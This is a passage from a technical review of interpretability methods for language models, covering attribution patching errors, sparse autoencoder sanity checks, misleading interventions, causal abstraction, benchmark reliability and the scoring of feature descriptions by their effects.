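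A further comparison removed this advantage by choosing up to ten latents on some prompts and ablating them on others. Sets chosen by gradient changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation or by regression slope in all 28 combinations. They changed it more than sets chosen by the selection statistic in 23 of the 28, but the average difference could have been due to the choice of tasks. The gradient sets were also chosen to maximise an estimate of the effect that the comparison measured. Latents with large slopes often barely fired on the test prompts, so ablating them changed little.

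The gradient and the regression differed most clearly in predicting the direction of an effect. When Guo and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, the gradient's forecast had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression's in only 17% to 35%.

The regression predicts an effect's direction less accurately than a coin flip would, but it may not usually predict the wrong direction, because Guo and colleagues also counted a forecast of zero as wrong. The regression often forecasts zero because it uses only the last token. For example, ablating a latent that fires on "Turkey" but not on "speak" in "In Turkey, people commonly speak" doesn't change the last token's score. Of the 548 latent–task pairs with a non-negligible first-order effect, 213 involved a latent that never fired at the last token.

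A fairer comparison uses only the 331 pairs for which both the regression and the gradient predicted a non-negligible effect of ablation. Their signs agreed in 217 of these (66%), which is better than chance but still unreliable. When the signs agreed, the regression typically overstated the first-order effect by a factor of 7.5 to 11. Regressions on scores averaged over the whole prompt almost never predicted zero, but they also overstated the effects and often had the wrong sign.

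The gradient predicted the sign of effects more accurately than their size. The average correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

### When the gradient fails

By definition, a gradient describes the effect of a very small edit. Guo and colleagues found that first-order effects almost perfectly matched measured effects for steering edits whose median change to the answer's probability was less than 0.1%. When edits were as large as a latent's maximum activation, the measured response differed from the first-order effect by more than half of that effect for 4% to 24% of the selected latents. At five times that size, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Researchers who steer strongly enough to change what a model writes may well be working in this range.

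Ablating several latents together can cause the same problem. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents. Gradient estimates implied that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely. When two latents were ablated individually on the same prompt, the estimates were close to the measured effects, which were tiny.

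Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace such errors mainly to the way the rest of the network responds to the edit. For an edit $\delta$, the largest part of the error is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In the example with output $x^2/4$, this term is the whole error. On the input where $x$ is 2, the gradient implies a change of −2, the correction adds 1, and the result is the true change of −1.

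Zhang and Wang tested gradient estimates on fourteen model-task pairs, mostly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task of choosing the correct name from two, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the edit into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. In one small model, the single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

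*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. A researcher can therefore measure the effects of intervening on a few components exactly and use the errors found there to correct the estimates for the rest.

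## What can a successful intervention fail to show?

When a researcher sets a latent to a new value and the network's answer changes as predicted, they learn what that edit does to the network. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that explaining what the network does without the edit requires further evidence.

### Edits with partly random dictionaries

If edits succeed because a dictionary contains the network's own units, a dictionary of arbitrary directions should do much worse. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the dictionaries' parts at or near random values. They scored the edits with the combined RAVEL score, the average of cause and isolation.

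| Dictionary | What stays random | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, to within about 37° | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also nearly matched the trained one on description scores, at 0.87 against 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5, and with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

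One objection is that these dictionaries are still partly trained, especially the soft-frozen one. Its encoder trains freely, and each decoder direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training can therefore give it a cosine of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit.

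A stricter limit, requiring a cosine of 0.95 with the starting point, weakens this reply. It lowered the largest possible overlap with a favoured direction to about 0.31, but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. Evidently, training can produce a good score without finding the network's own directions.

One reason may be that this version of RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer, and the mask can choose thousands. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used the same procedure on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. To change a city's country, the mask selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents, depending on the dictionary, and a successful edit with that many latents is weak evidence about any one of them.

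The RAVEL score does detect some bad dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled a trained dictionary's decoder directions, so that each latent kept its activations but had another latent's direction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, the same score as a wholly random dictionary. The description score stayed at 0.79 because it depends only on when a latent fires. An intervention test can therefore reveal a mismatch between encoder and decoder that no description test can.

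Korznikov and colleagues also compared the dictionaries at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B. All of them, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, so these similar scores are little evidence about random dictionaries.

### Waking an idle pathway

An edit can also produce the right answer by a route that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

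$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal passes through $h_3$. The first unit also holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. One would expect the same output if the direction carried $x$, but $h_3$ still holds 1. The edit changed the output by using the difference in $h_1$ between the runs to change $h_2$, which is inactive on every real input.

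Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task where the model must choose between "Mary" and "John". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the output in a chosen way. They applied it to the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Swapping the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping all the layer's hidden neurons at once increased it by 8%.

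At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer have no effect on the rest of the model. Removing this disconnected part from the trained direction reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction trained on the model's running state had an effect of 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5%. (An effect above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.) Other experiments also supported the view that the model uses this second direction.

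Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a genuine direction can also fail this check. In the three-unit network, the direction of $h_3$ is plainly genuine. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the edit then makes only a fifth of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

The same calculation for the misleading direction leaves two fifths of the change, so here the check favours the wrong direction. Rescaling the remaining parts to unit length doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. The check can use more information in GPT-2, where hundreds of dimensions reach the rest of the model instead of one.

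Wu and colleagues also note that the feed-forward direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed choices is too strict a test. Several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't reverse the choice alone.

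The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues regard these as facts about the geometry of the network, and say the three-unit network can be described as copying its input in two ways, much as $x - x + x$ contains $x$ twice. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions, but in GPT-2 the equivalent rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. They also consider another description, in which the layer contains two signals that always cancel, but find it implausible because the same would have to hold in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components.

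The swap of the whole layer is probably the best evidence for their side, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize this comparison by proving that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole layer has an effect of −8% and one direction has an effect of 46.7%, the rest must contribute about −55%. A part can exceed the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect, and this can happen even if the part doesn't isolate the concept.

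Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of these excesses.

Sparse autoencoders aren't trained on the model's answers, so interventions on their latents are less likely to work by activating idle pathways. But choosing latents by the size of their effects, or with a trained mask, brings back some of the risk.

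### Activations that no text produces

Even a swap between two real texts can create an unnatural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside it, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce an activation outside the natural region, for almost any shape that region could have.

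They also measured the problem in language models. SAE reconstructions, DAS, and edits that add the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts all produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one. The SAE result is for whole reconstructions. An edit that keeps the reconstruction error would normally stay closer to the original activation.

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that such interventions are invalid. The unnatural part of an activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore it. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is otherwise inactive, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Whether it matters also depends on what the researcher wants to show. Grant and colleagues also trained DAS with a penalty for unnatural activations, which made its edits more natural without reducing their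 accuracy.

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an edit pushed activity beyond its natural range. The researchers switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

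On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS relied heavily on the easily detectable kinds of planted pathway when they were present during its training. These pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of its successes.

On the same task, two common measures of how unnatural an edited activation is did little to help identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The edits that used this wrong pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations.

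Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They reran each edit while holding every later neuron within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

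In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of depending on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on subject–verb agreement showed these signs, but only with a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The problem looks rare for ordinary edits, although this check could miss pathways whose neurons all stay within range.

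### Ablations that other parts make up for

An ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a latent that the network uses look unnecessary. The spare copies of information discussed earlier, which are active even before the ablation, can cause this. So can backup components, which are normally idle but become active when another component is ablated. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that found such components in large language models.

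Suppose a latent adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later component that was inactive adds 1.5, so the measured drop is only 0.5 rather than 2. The researcher could hold the later component at its normal value and ablate the latent again, which would show the full drop of 2. But the network may never produce that combination of values without intervention.

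Ablating several latents together can reveal effects that single ablations miss, if the group includes the backup latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this on a task in which the prompt pairs trigger words with arbitrary labels, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find". The researchers removed nine latents that were active on nearly all of these prompts, and accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. These results show that the group matters, but not that each of the nine latents is necessary.

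The result also depends on the dictionary. On a simple copying task, removing five latents from one dictionary left accuracy at 95.7%, while removing five from another left it at 65.1%.

### Effects that change with context

A latent always adds the same direction to its own layer, but later layers can respond to it differently in different texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, from July 2026, removed each latent in up to 64 contexts to measure how much its effects vary.

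The study compared two groups of latents in three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One group helps change the country the model gives for a city, and the other is active when the model copies words or follows rules given in the prompt. The table shows how many latents changed the logits in one consistent direction.

| Latents | Dictionary | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| City's country | ReLU | 5 of 7,715 |
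| City's country | TopK | 14 of 1,167 |
| City's country | Matryoshka | 6 of 1,750 |
| Copying and rules | All three | 3 of 239 |

It makes sense that copying latents don't have a fixed effect, since they have to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The effects of the country latents more often varied within a few directions, in 14% to 36% of cases depending on the dictionary.

These figures don't show that nearly all effect claims are false, because the test requires a similar pattern of change across the whole vocabulary. A latent could make "France" more likely in every context and still fail because its effects on other words vary. The method also couldn't assign any pattern to 159 of the 239 copying and rule latents, or to 4,760 of the 7,715 country latents in the ReLU dictionary. But an effect measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the effect on another, so a claim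 about a latent should state the contexts in which it is supposed to hold.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if every edit is natural and every effect is consistent, more than one explanation may fit. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a high-level explanation to fit a network. The researcher links each variable in the explanation to some part of the network, and chooses a rule $\tau$ that translates the network's state into values of those variables. The explanation $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the researcher allows,

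$$\tau\left(N_{i^*}(x)\right) = H_i(x)$$

where $i^*$ is the matching intervention on the network. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as intervening on the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) estimates how often the two agree on the output.

Two explanations can both reach an IIA of 100%. For example, a network that adds three numbers might have a layer that holds them, $h = (a, b, c)$. One explanation is that the network computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$. Another is that it computes $b + c$ and then adds $a$.

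Suppose a researcher runs the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ and swaps in values from a run on $(5, 4, 6)$. If they link $a + b$ to the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the swap changes the layer to $(4, 5, 3)$ and the output is 12, as the first explanation predicts ($9 + 3$). If they link $b + c$ to $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the layer becomes $(1, 4.5, 5.5)$ and the output is 11, as the second predicts ($1 + 10$). Both explanations pass this test for every pair of inputs, yet the network may add all three numbers at once.

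Testing more layers would help. If a later layer holds only $a + b$ and $c$, no edit there can replace $b + c$ without changing $a$, so the second explanation fails. But large networks allow many more possibilities. Grant and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues among researchers who have shown that circuits and features can be redundant, or combine in ways that are hard to list.

The problem becomes much worse if the researcher can choose any mapping between the variables and the network. Liu and Chen cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that the result depends on several assumptions, including a powerful nonlinear mapping.

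In the adding network, for example, a flexible mapping could work out $a$, $b$ and $c$ from any layer that still determines them, and compute $a + b$ itself. After the swap, it could return the activation for some input with the required total. The network would then give the predicted answer, but the mapping would have done the addition that the explanation attributes to the network.

Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues as noting that even a linear mapping can sometimes have a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping has learned the task. A claim about one latent is less vulnerable to this problem, because training fixes the latent's direction before the test and leaves no mapping to adjust.

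### Unreliable benchmark scores

Researchers also need reliable scores. In May 2026, Chanin audited the benchmarks in SAEBench and found serious faults in two that rely on ablation. Spurious Correlation Removal turns the professor-and-nurse experiment by Marks and colleagues into a score. It ablates the latents most associated with a concept such as gender and measures how much this reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a classifier for each of several professions, ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'.

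With 500 latents ablated, both benchmark scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer. The Spurious Correlation Removal score also fell for two of four dictionaries at its usual setting of ten latents. Falling scores might mean that training makes dictionaries worse, so Chanin also tested the benchmarks on artificial data with known features.

There, at the usual setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well a dictionary recovered the true directions. Spurious Correlation Removal scores had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, the correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse.

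RAVEL and description scoring were more dependable in other respects. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one dictionary, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest score difference between two dictionaries, each run once, that is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
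| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

RAVEL's cause score was the noisiest of the three, with a standard deviation of 2.8% of its average, compared with 0.5% for description scoring. The combined score varied by just 0.2%, which is possible only if the errors in the cause and isolation scores almost cancel. Some runs probably use a stronger edit, which changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs the others more often.

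Someone who wants to know whether latents change the intended attribute needs the cause score and should average it over several runs. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or description scoring against known features, because both require real language, which the artificial data don't contain.

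## Can a feature model be tested on interventions it has not seen?

A researcher who steers a latent and then reads the output can nearly always find a description that fits it. To guard against this, they can write down beforehand what changing the latent will do, then score that prediction on inputs and edits not used to form it. Mehrer and colleagues did something similar in monkeys, using a network to predict the effects of stimulation.

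### What the test needs

A claim about a feature must predict a result specific enough to be proved wrong. "This latent represents Turkey" is too vague, so a researcher might instead predict that steering with the latent makes "Turkish" more likely in prompts about languages. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, used a strict procedure to test such predictions. Before computing any held-out result for a model, the researchers fixed the data split, the layers, the method for finding a direction, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. They then scored the held-out data once and reported every outcome, including the failures.

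Ideally, the test uses new edits as well as new inputs. A researcher who based a description on moderate steering could test it with stronger steering or with ablation. Effects at one strength are a poor guide to effects at another. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), researchers steered latents by one, two and four standard deviations while a model answered multiple-choice questions. For the latents they had selected, the effect grew with both increases in strength in only 51.8% of 8,256 cases.

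The same experiment shows why the test needs control latents. For randomly chosen active latents, the figure was 46.6%. A prediction that stronger steering would have a larger effect would have been right almost as often for a random latent as for the selected one, so its success would be little evidence about the selected latent.

The last part is a measure of surprise. If a forecast gives probability $q$ to what happens, its surprise is $-\log_2 q$ bits. For example, if it gives an 80% chance that "Turkish" becomes more likely, the surprise is 0.32 bits if that happens and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. A useful feature model's forecasts should have less surprise, on average, than forecasts based on another latent's description.

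### Intervention scoring

The closest existing method is intervention scoring, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced in 2024. The procedure uses 40 prompts per latent, 10 to write a description and 30 to score it:

1. Cut each prompt off at the first token on which the latent fires.
2. Steer with the latent on the 10 prompts, and show a language model the tokens whose probabilities rose most. It writes a short description, such as "numbers".
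3. On the other 30 prompts, let the model under study write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once while steering.
4. Show each passage to a scoring model and record the probability it gives to the description.

The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

where $z$ is the description, $i$ is the steered text and $g$ is the normal text. If the scoring model gives "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal one, that pair contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

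This score measures how well the text predicts the description, whereas a forecast goes from the description to the text. By Bayes' rule, the two are closely linked:

$$\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z) = \log p(i \mid z) - \log p(i)$$

The text makes the description more likely by the same factor as the description makes the text more likely. This is exactly true only if the scoring model's probabilities are consistent with one another, and a real language model's probabilities may not be.

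A strong enough edit can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe no matter which latent was edited. The study therefore compared latents at equal KL divergence from the model's normal output. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than latents from a random dictionary, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were low in early layers.

The weak negative correlation that Arad and colleagues cite is between this study's intervention scores and its activation-based scores. It suggests that some latents are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. For example, one latent made the model write words about reputation, but the study found no simple description of the texts that activate it. The correlation doesn't show that descriptions that predict activations well predict effects badly, because the study used different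 descriptions for the two scores, one written from activating texts and the other from effects.

Intervention scoring used new prompts, but the kind of edit was the same as the one used to write the description. The researchers also tuned the steering strength on the scoring prompts. The method therefore hardly tests descriptions on new edits.

### Descriptions written from effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to describe a latent by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj uses the logit lens, without any intervention, to list the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes or suppresses. TokenChange holds the latent at a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

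To test a description, a judge compared it with three sets of texts, one steered with the described latent and two steered with random other latents, all at matched KL divergence. The judge had to pick the set that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For latents from the running state of Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 56.5% of the time with VocabProj descriptions, 54.9% with TokenChange descriptions, and 49.2% with descriptions written from activating texts. The descriptions written from activating texts therefore contain some information about effects, though less than descriptions written from the effects themselves.

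Combining evidence about what activates a latent with evidence about what steering with it promotes gave the best results for most kinds of latent. For example, one latent fires on sentences about business and competition, and steering with it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

The three-way choice is an easy test because the effects of two random latents will rarely resemble those of the latent being tested. Control latents that fire on similar texts would be harder to tell apart from it, like the hard negatives used to test descriptions of activations.

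Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worked from effects to inputs. They took latents that had never fired on a large set of texts and tried to activate them with prompts based on their output descriptions and token lists. This worked for 62% of such latents in the running state and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. The token lists evidently helped more than the descriptions, since the prompt was just a start marker and one token in 73% of the successes and a sentence written from the descriptions in only 12%.

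### Descriptions of both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that describes what activates a latent, what the latent promotes and how the two are connected. DAFI runs its own experiments to check these descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds.

The input score combines how often a latent fires on texts that fit its description with how often it stays inactive on texts that almost fit. The output score is the share of the total rise in logits that falls on tokens the description covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that steering suppresses.

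| Method | Latents tested | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, an agent that describes inputs | 100 | 78.3% | – |
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% |

DAFI's lead over TokenChange probably overstates how much better its descriptions are. DAFI's agent sees its scores while revising, keeps its best round, and can replace the steering prompts if the output score is low, while TokenChange gets one attempt. A fairer comparison would freeze both descriptions and test them on edits that neither method had seen.

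Better evidence comes from the steering benchmark AxBench, where Liu and colleagues used the descriptions to choose latents and then compared held-out steering scores. In Gemma-2-2B, the latents DAFI chose scored 23.2% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than latents chosen with the older output score of Arad and colleagues. So the output score did slightly worse than no selection here, although it had helped in a larger version of Gemma 2.

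DAFI produced good descriptions of both ends for 215 of 250 latents. The two ends had the same meaning in only 29% of these. In another 64%, the meanings differed but were clearly related. For example, one latent fires on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". Liu and colleagues found no supported connection in the remaining 7%, which include a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

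In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a latent directly from its decoder direction. The model was rewarded when another model could use its description to write texts that made the latent fire, but never for predicting the latent's effects. Even so, on the three-way choice from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the judge succeeded 71% and 72% of the time with these descriptions at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, on latents not used in training, compared with at most 64% with existing descriptions.

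Better descriptions of activations can thus also predict effects better, but not at every layer. Nine tenths of the way through Gemma-2-9B, the new descriptions scored above 80% on inputs but lower on outputs than at any of the other four depths tested. At one layer of Gemma-2-27B, every method scored between 33% and 40% on outputs, close to chance.

### Replacing latents with their predicted activations

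A researcher can also use descriptions to run part of the network. They replace the true activations $z$ with activations $\hat{z}$ that a judge predicts from the descriptions, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. If they keep the reconstruction error, the output $F$ changes, to first order, by

$$\sum_j (\hat{z}_j - z_j)\; d_j\cdot\nabla F$$

Each prediction error counts in proportion to the output's sensitivity to the latent being predicted, so an error about a latent that has no effect on the output doesn't count. Suppose the judge is off by 3 for a latent with a sensitivity of 0.01 and by 0.5 for a latent with a sensitivity of 0.4. The larger error changes the output by 0.03 and the smaller one by 0.2.

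The ablation score from Bills and colleagues applied this idea to single neurons. Like that score, substitution tests only the response claim.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used a transcoder on Pythia-160M. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 latents, of which at most 32 were active at any token. They gave Llama 3 8B each latent's one-sentence description and a text, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should fire. They then rescaled the ratings to match the usual spread of each latent's activations and kept the 32 largest.

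Replacing every latent made the model predict text about as badly as setting the layer's output to zero. It performed like a version of Pythia that had completed only 10–15% of its training. Some of this damage came from the transcoder, which reduced performance to that of Pythia 25% of the way through training even with the true activations. Replacing only the latents that had the best descriptions was still only slightly better than setting those latents to zero. Replacing randomly chosen latents was worse than zeroing them.

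The main cause was false positives. A judge that rejects 99% of inactive latents would still accept about 330 of them at each token, ten times the number that are active. The actual judge rejected about 80%, which would leave roughly 6,500 false positives. Rescaling removed many of these, but also many correct predictions. A description can therefore do well on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts and still be far too vague to use in running the network.

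The failure may be due more to the one-sentence descriptions than to the latents. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose question whether a latent's meaning must fit into a few words for the latent to be interpretable. They looked at four texts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and picked the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. A judge who saw example texts might therefore do better at substitution too. But finding one odd text among five is much easier than rejecting thousands of inactive latents at every token.

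Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models instead of a dictionary. One describes a whole activation in English, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variance in three Claude models. It objects that this score compares only the vectors, so a description could help rebuild an activation even if its statements are false.

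### How many interventions are enough?

Each of these scores is an average over a limited number of tests. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how many tests a claim needs. The researcher first specifies which inputs and edits the claim covers, and gives each test a score between 0 and 1. If they fix the number of tests $n$ in advance, the measured average will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

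$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests. A researcher who tests many latents and reports the best one needs more, because some will score well by luck. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of latents. With the 24,576 latents in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, each would need about 2,760 tests.

The formula doesn't apply if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee handles this with a betting method. To test a candidate average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and multiplies it after each test by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, where $Y$ is the test's score and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen beforehand. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the researcher can reject $m$, no matter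 how often they have checked the results.

Asiaee applied this to circuits of attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. Asiaee copied the heads' activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. For a 13-head circuit, 102 tests were enough to show an average recovery of at least 0.90, and 357 to show at least 0.95. A method that doesn't use the scores' low variance needed 1,875 tests for 0.90 and hadn't established 0.95 after 2,000.

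A three-head circuit also passed the 0.90 mark after 110 tests, so more than one explanation can have the same guarantee. Asiaee accepts that the method makes the estimate reliable but can't show that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

The guarantee also depends on the chosen edits. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee cut one layer from 512 units to 256 and exchanged some of the remaining units' values between images. When each unit's value had a 10% chance of being exchanged, the smaller network's output matched the original's 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the outputs matched 69% of the time.

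### Single latents and language-model judges

Apart from substitution, the methods that use descriptions score one latent at a time, so they miss effects that appear only when several latents change together. Substitution changes many latents, but Paulo and Belrose applied it to only one layer at a time because they expected rewriting every feed-forward layer to make the model unusable. None of these methods tests claims about how latents in one layer affect latents in the next.

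Most of them also use a language model as judge. Liu and colleagues had a second model repeat the grading, and it agreed with the first on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions about output descriptions and 80% of those about how the two ends are connected. This agreement is reasonable, but small differences between methods could still depend on which model is the judge.

A researcher who forecasts something measurable doesn't need a judge. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) forecasts how stable a latent's steering effect will be and how far that effect will spread, using statistics such as the latent's decoder direction and which other latents fire with it.

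In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the output itself after an edit. They replaced activations in "Paris is the capital of" with those from a similar prompt about Rome, and the trained models predicted whether the answer would change, and to what. A copy of the edited model generally learned this better than other models did. The edits replaced whole activations across several layers, not single latents. The predictions also come from another network, so a researcher could have a correct prediction of an edit's result without knowing why it happens.
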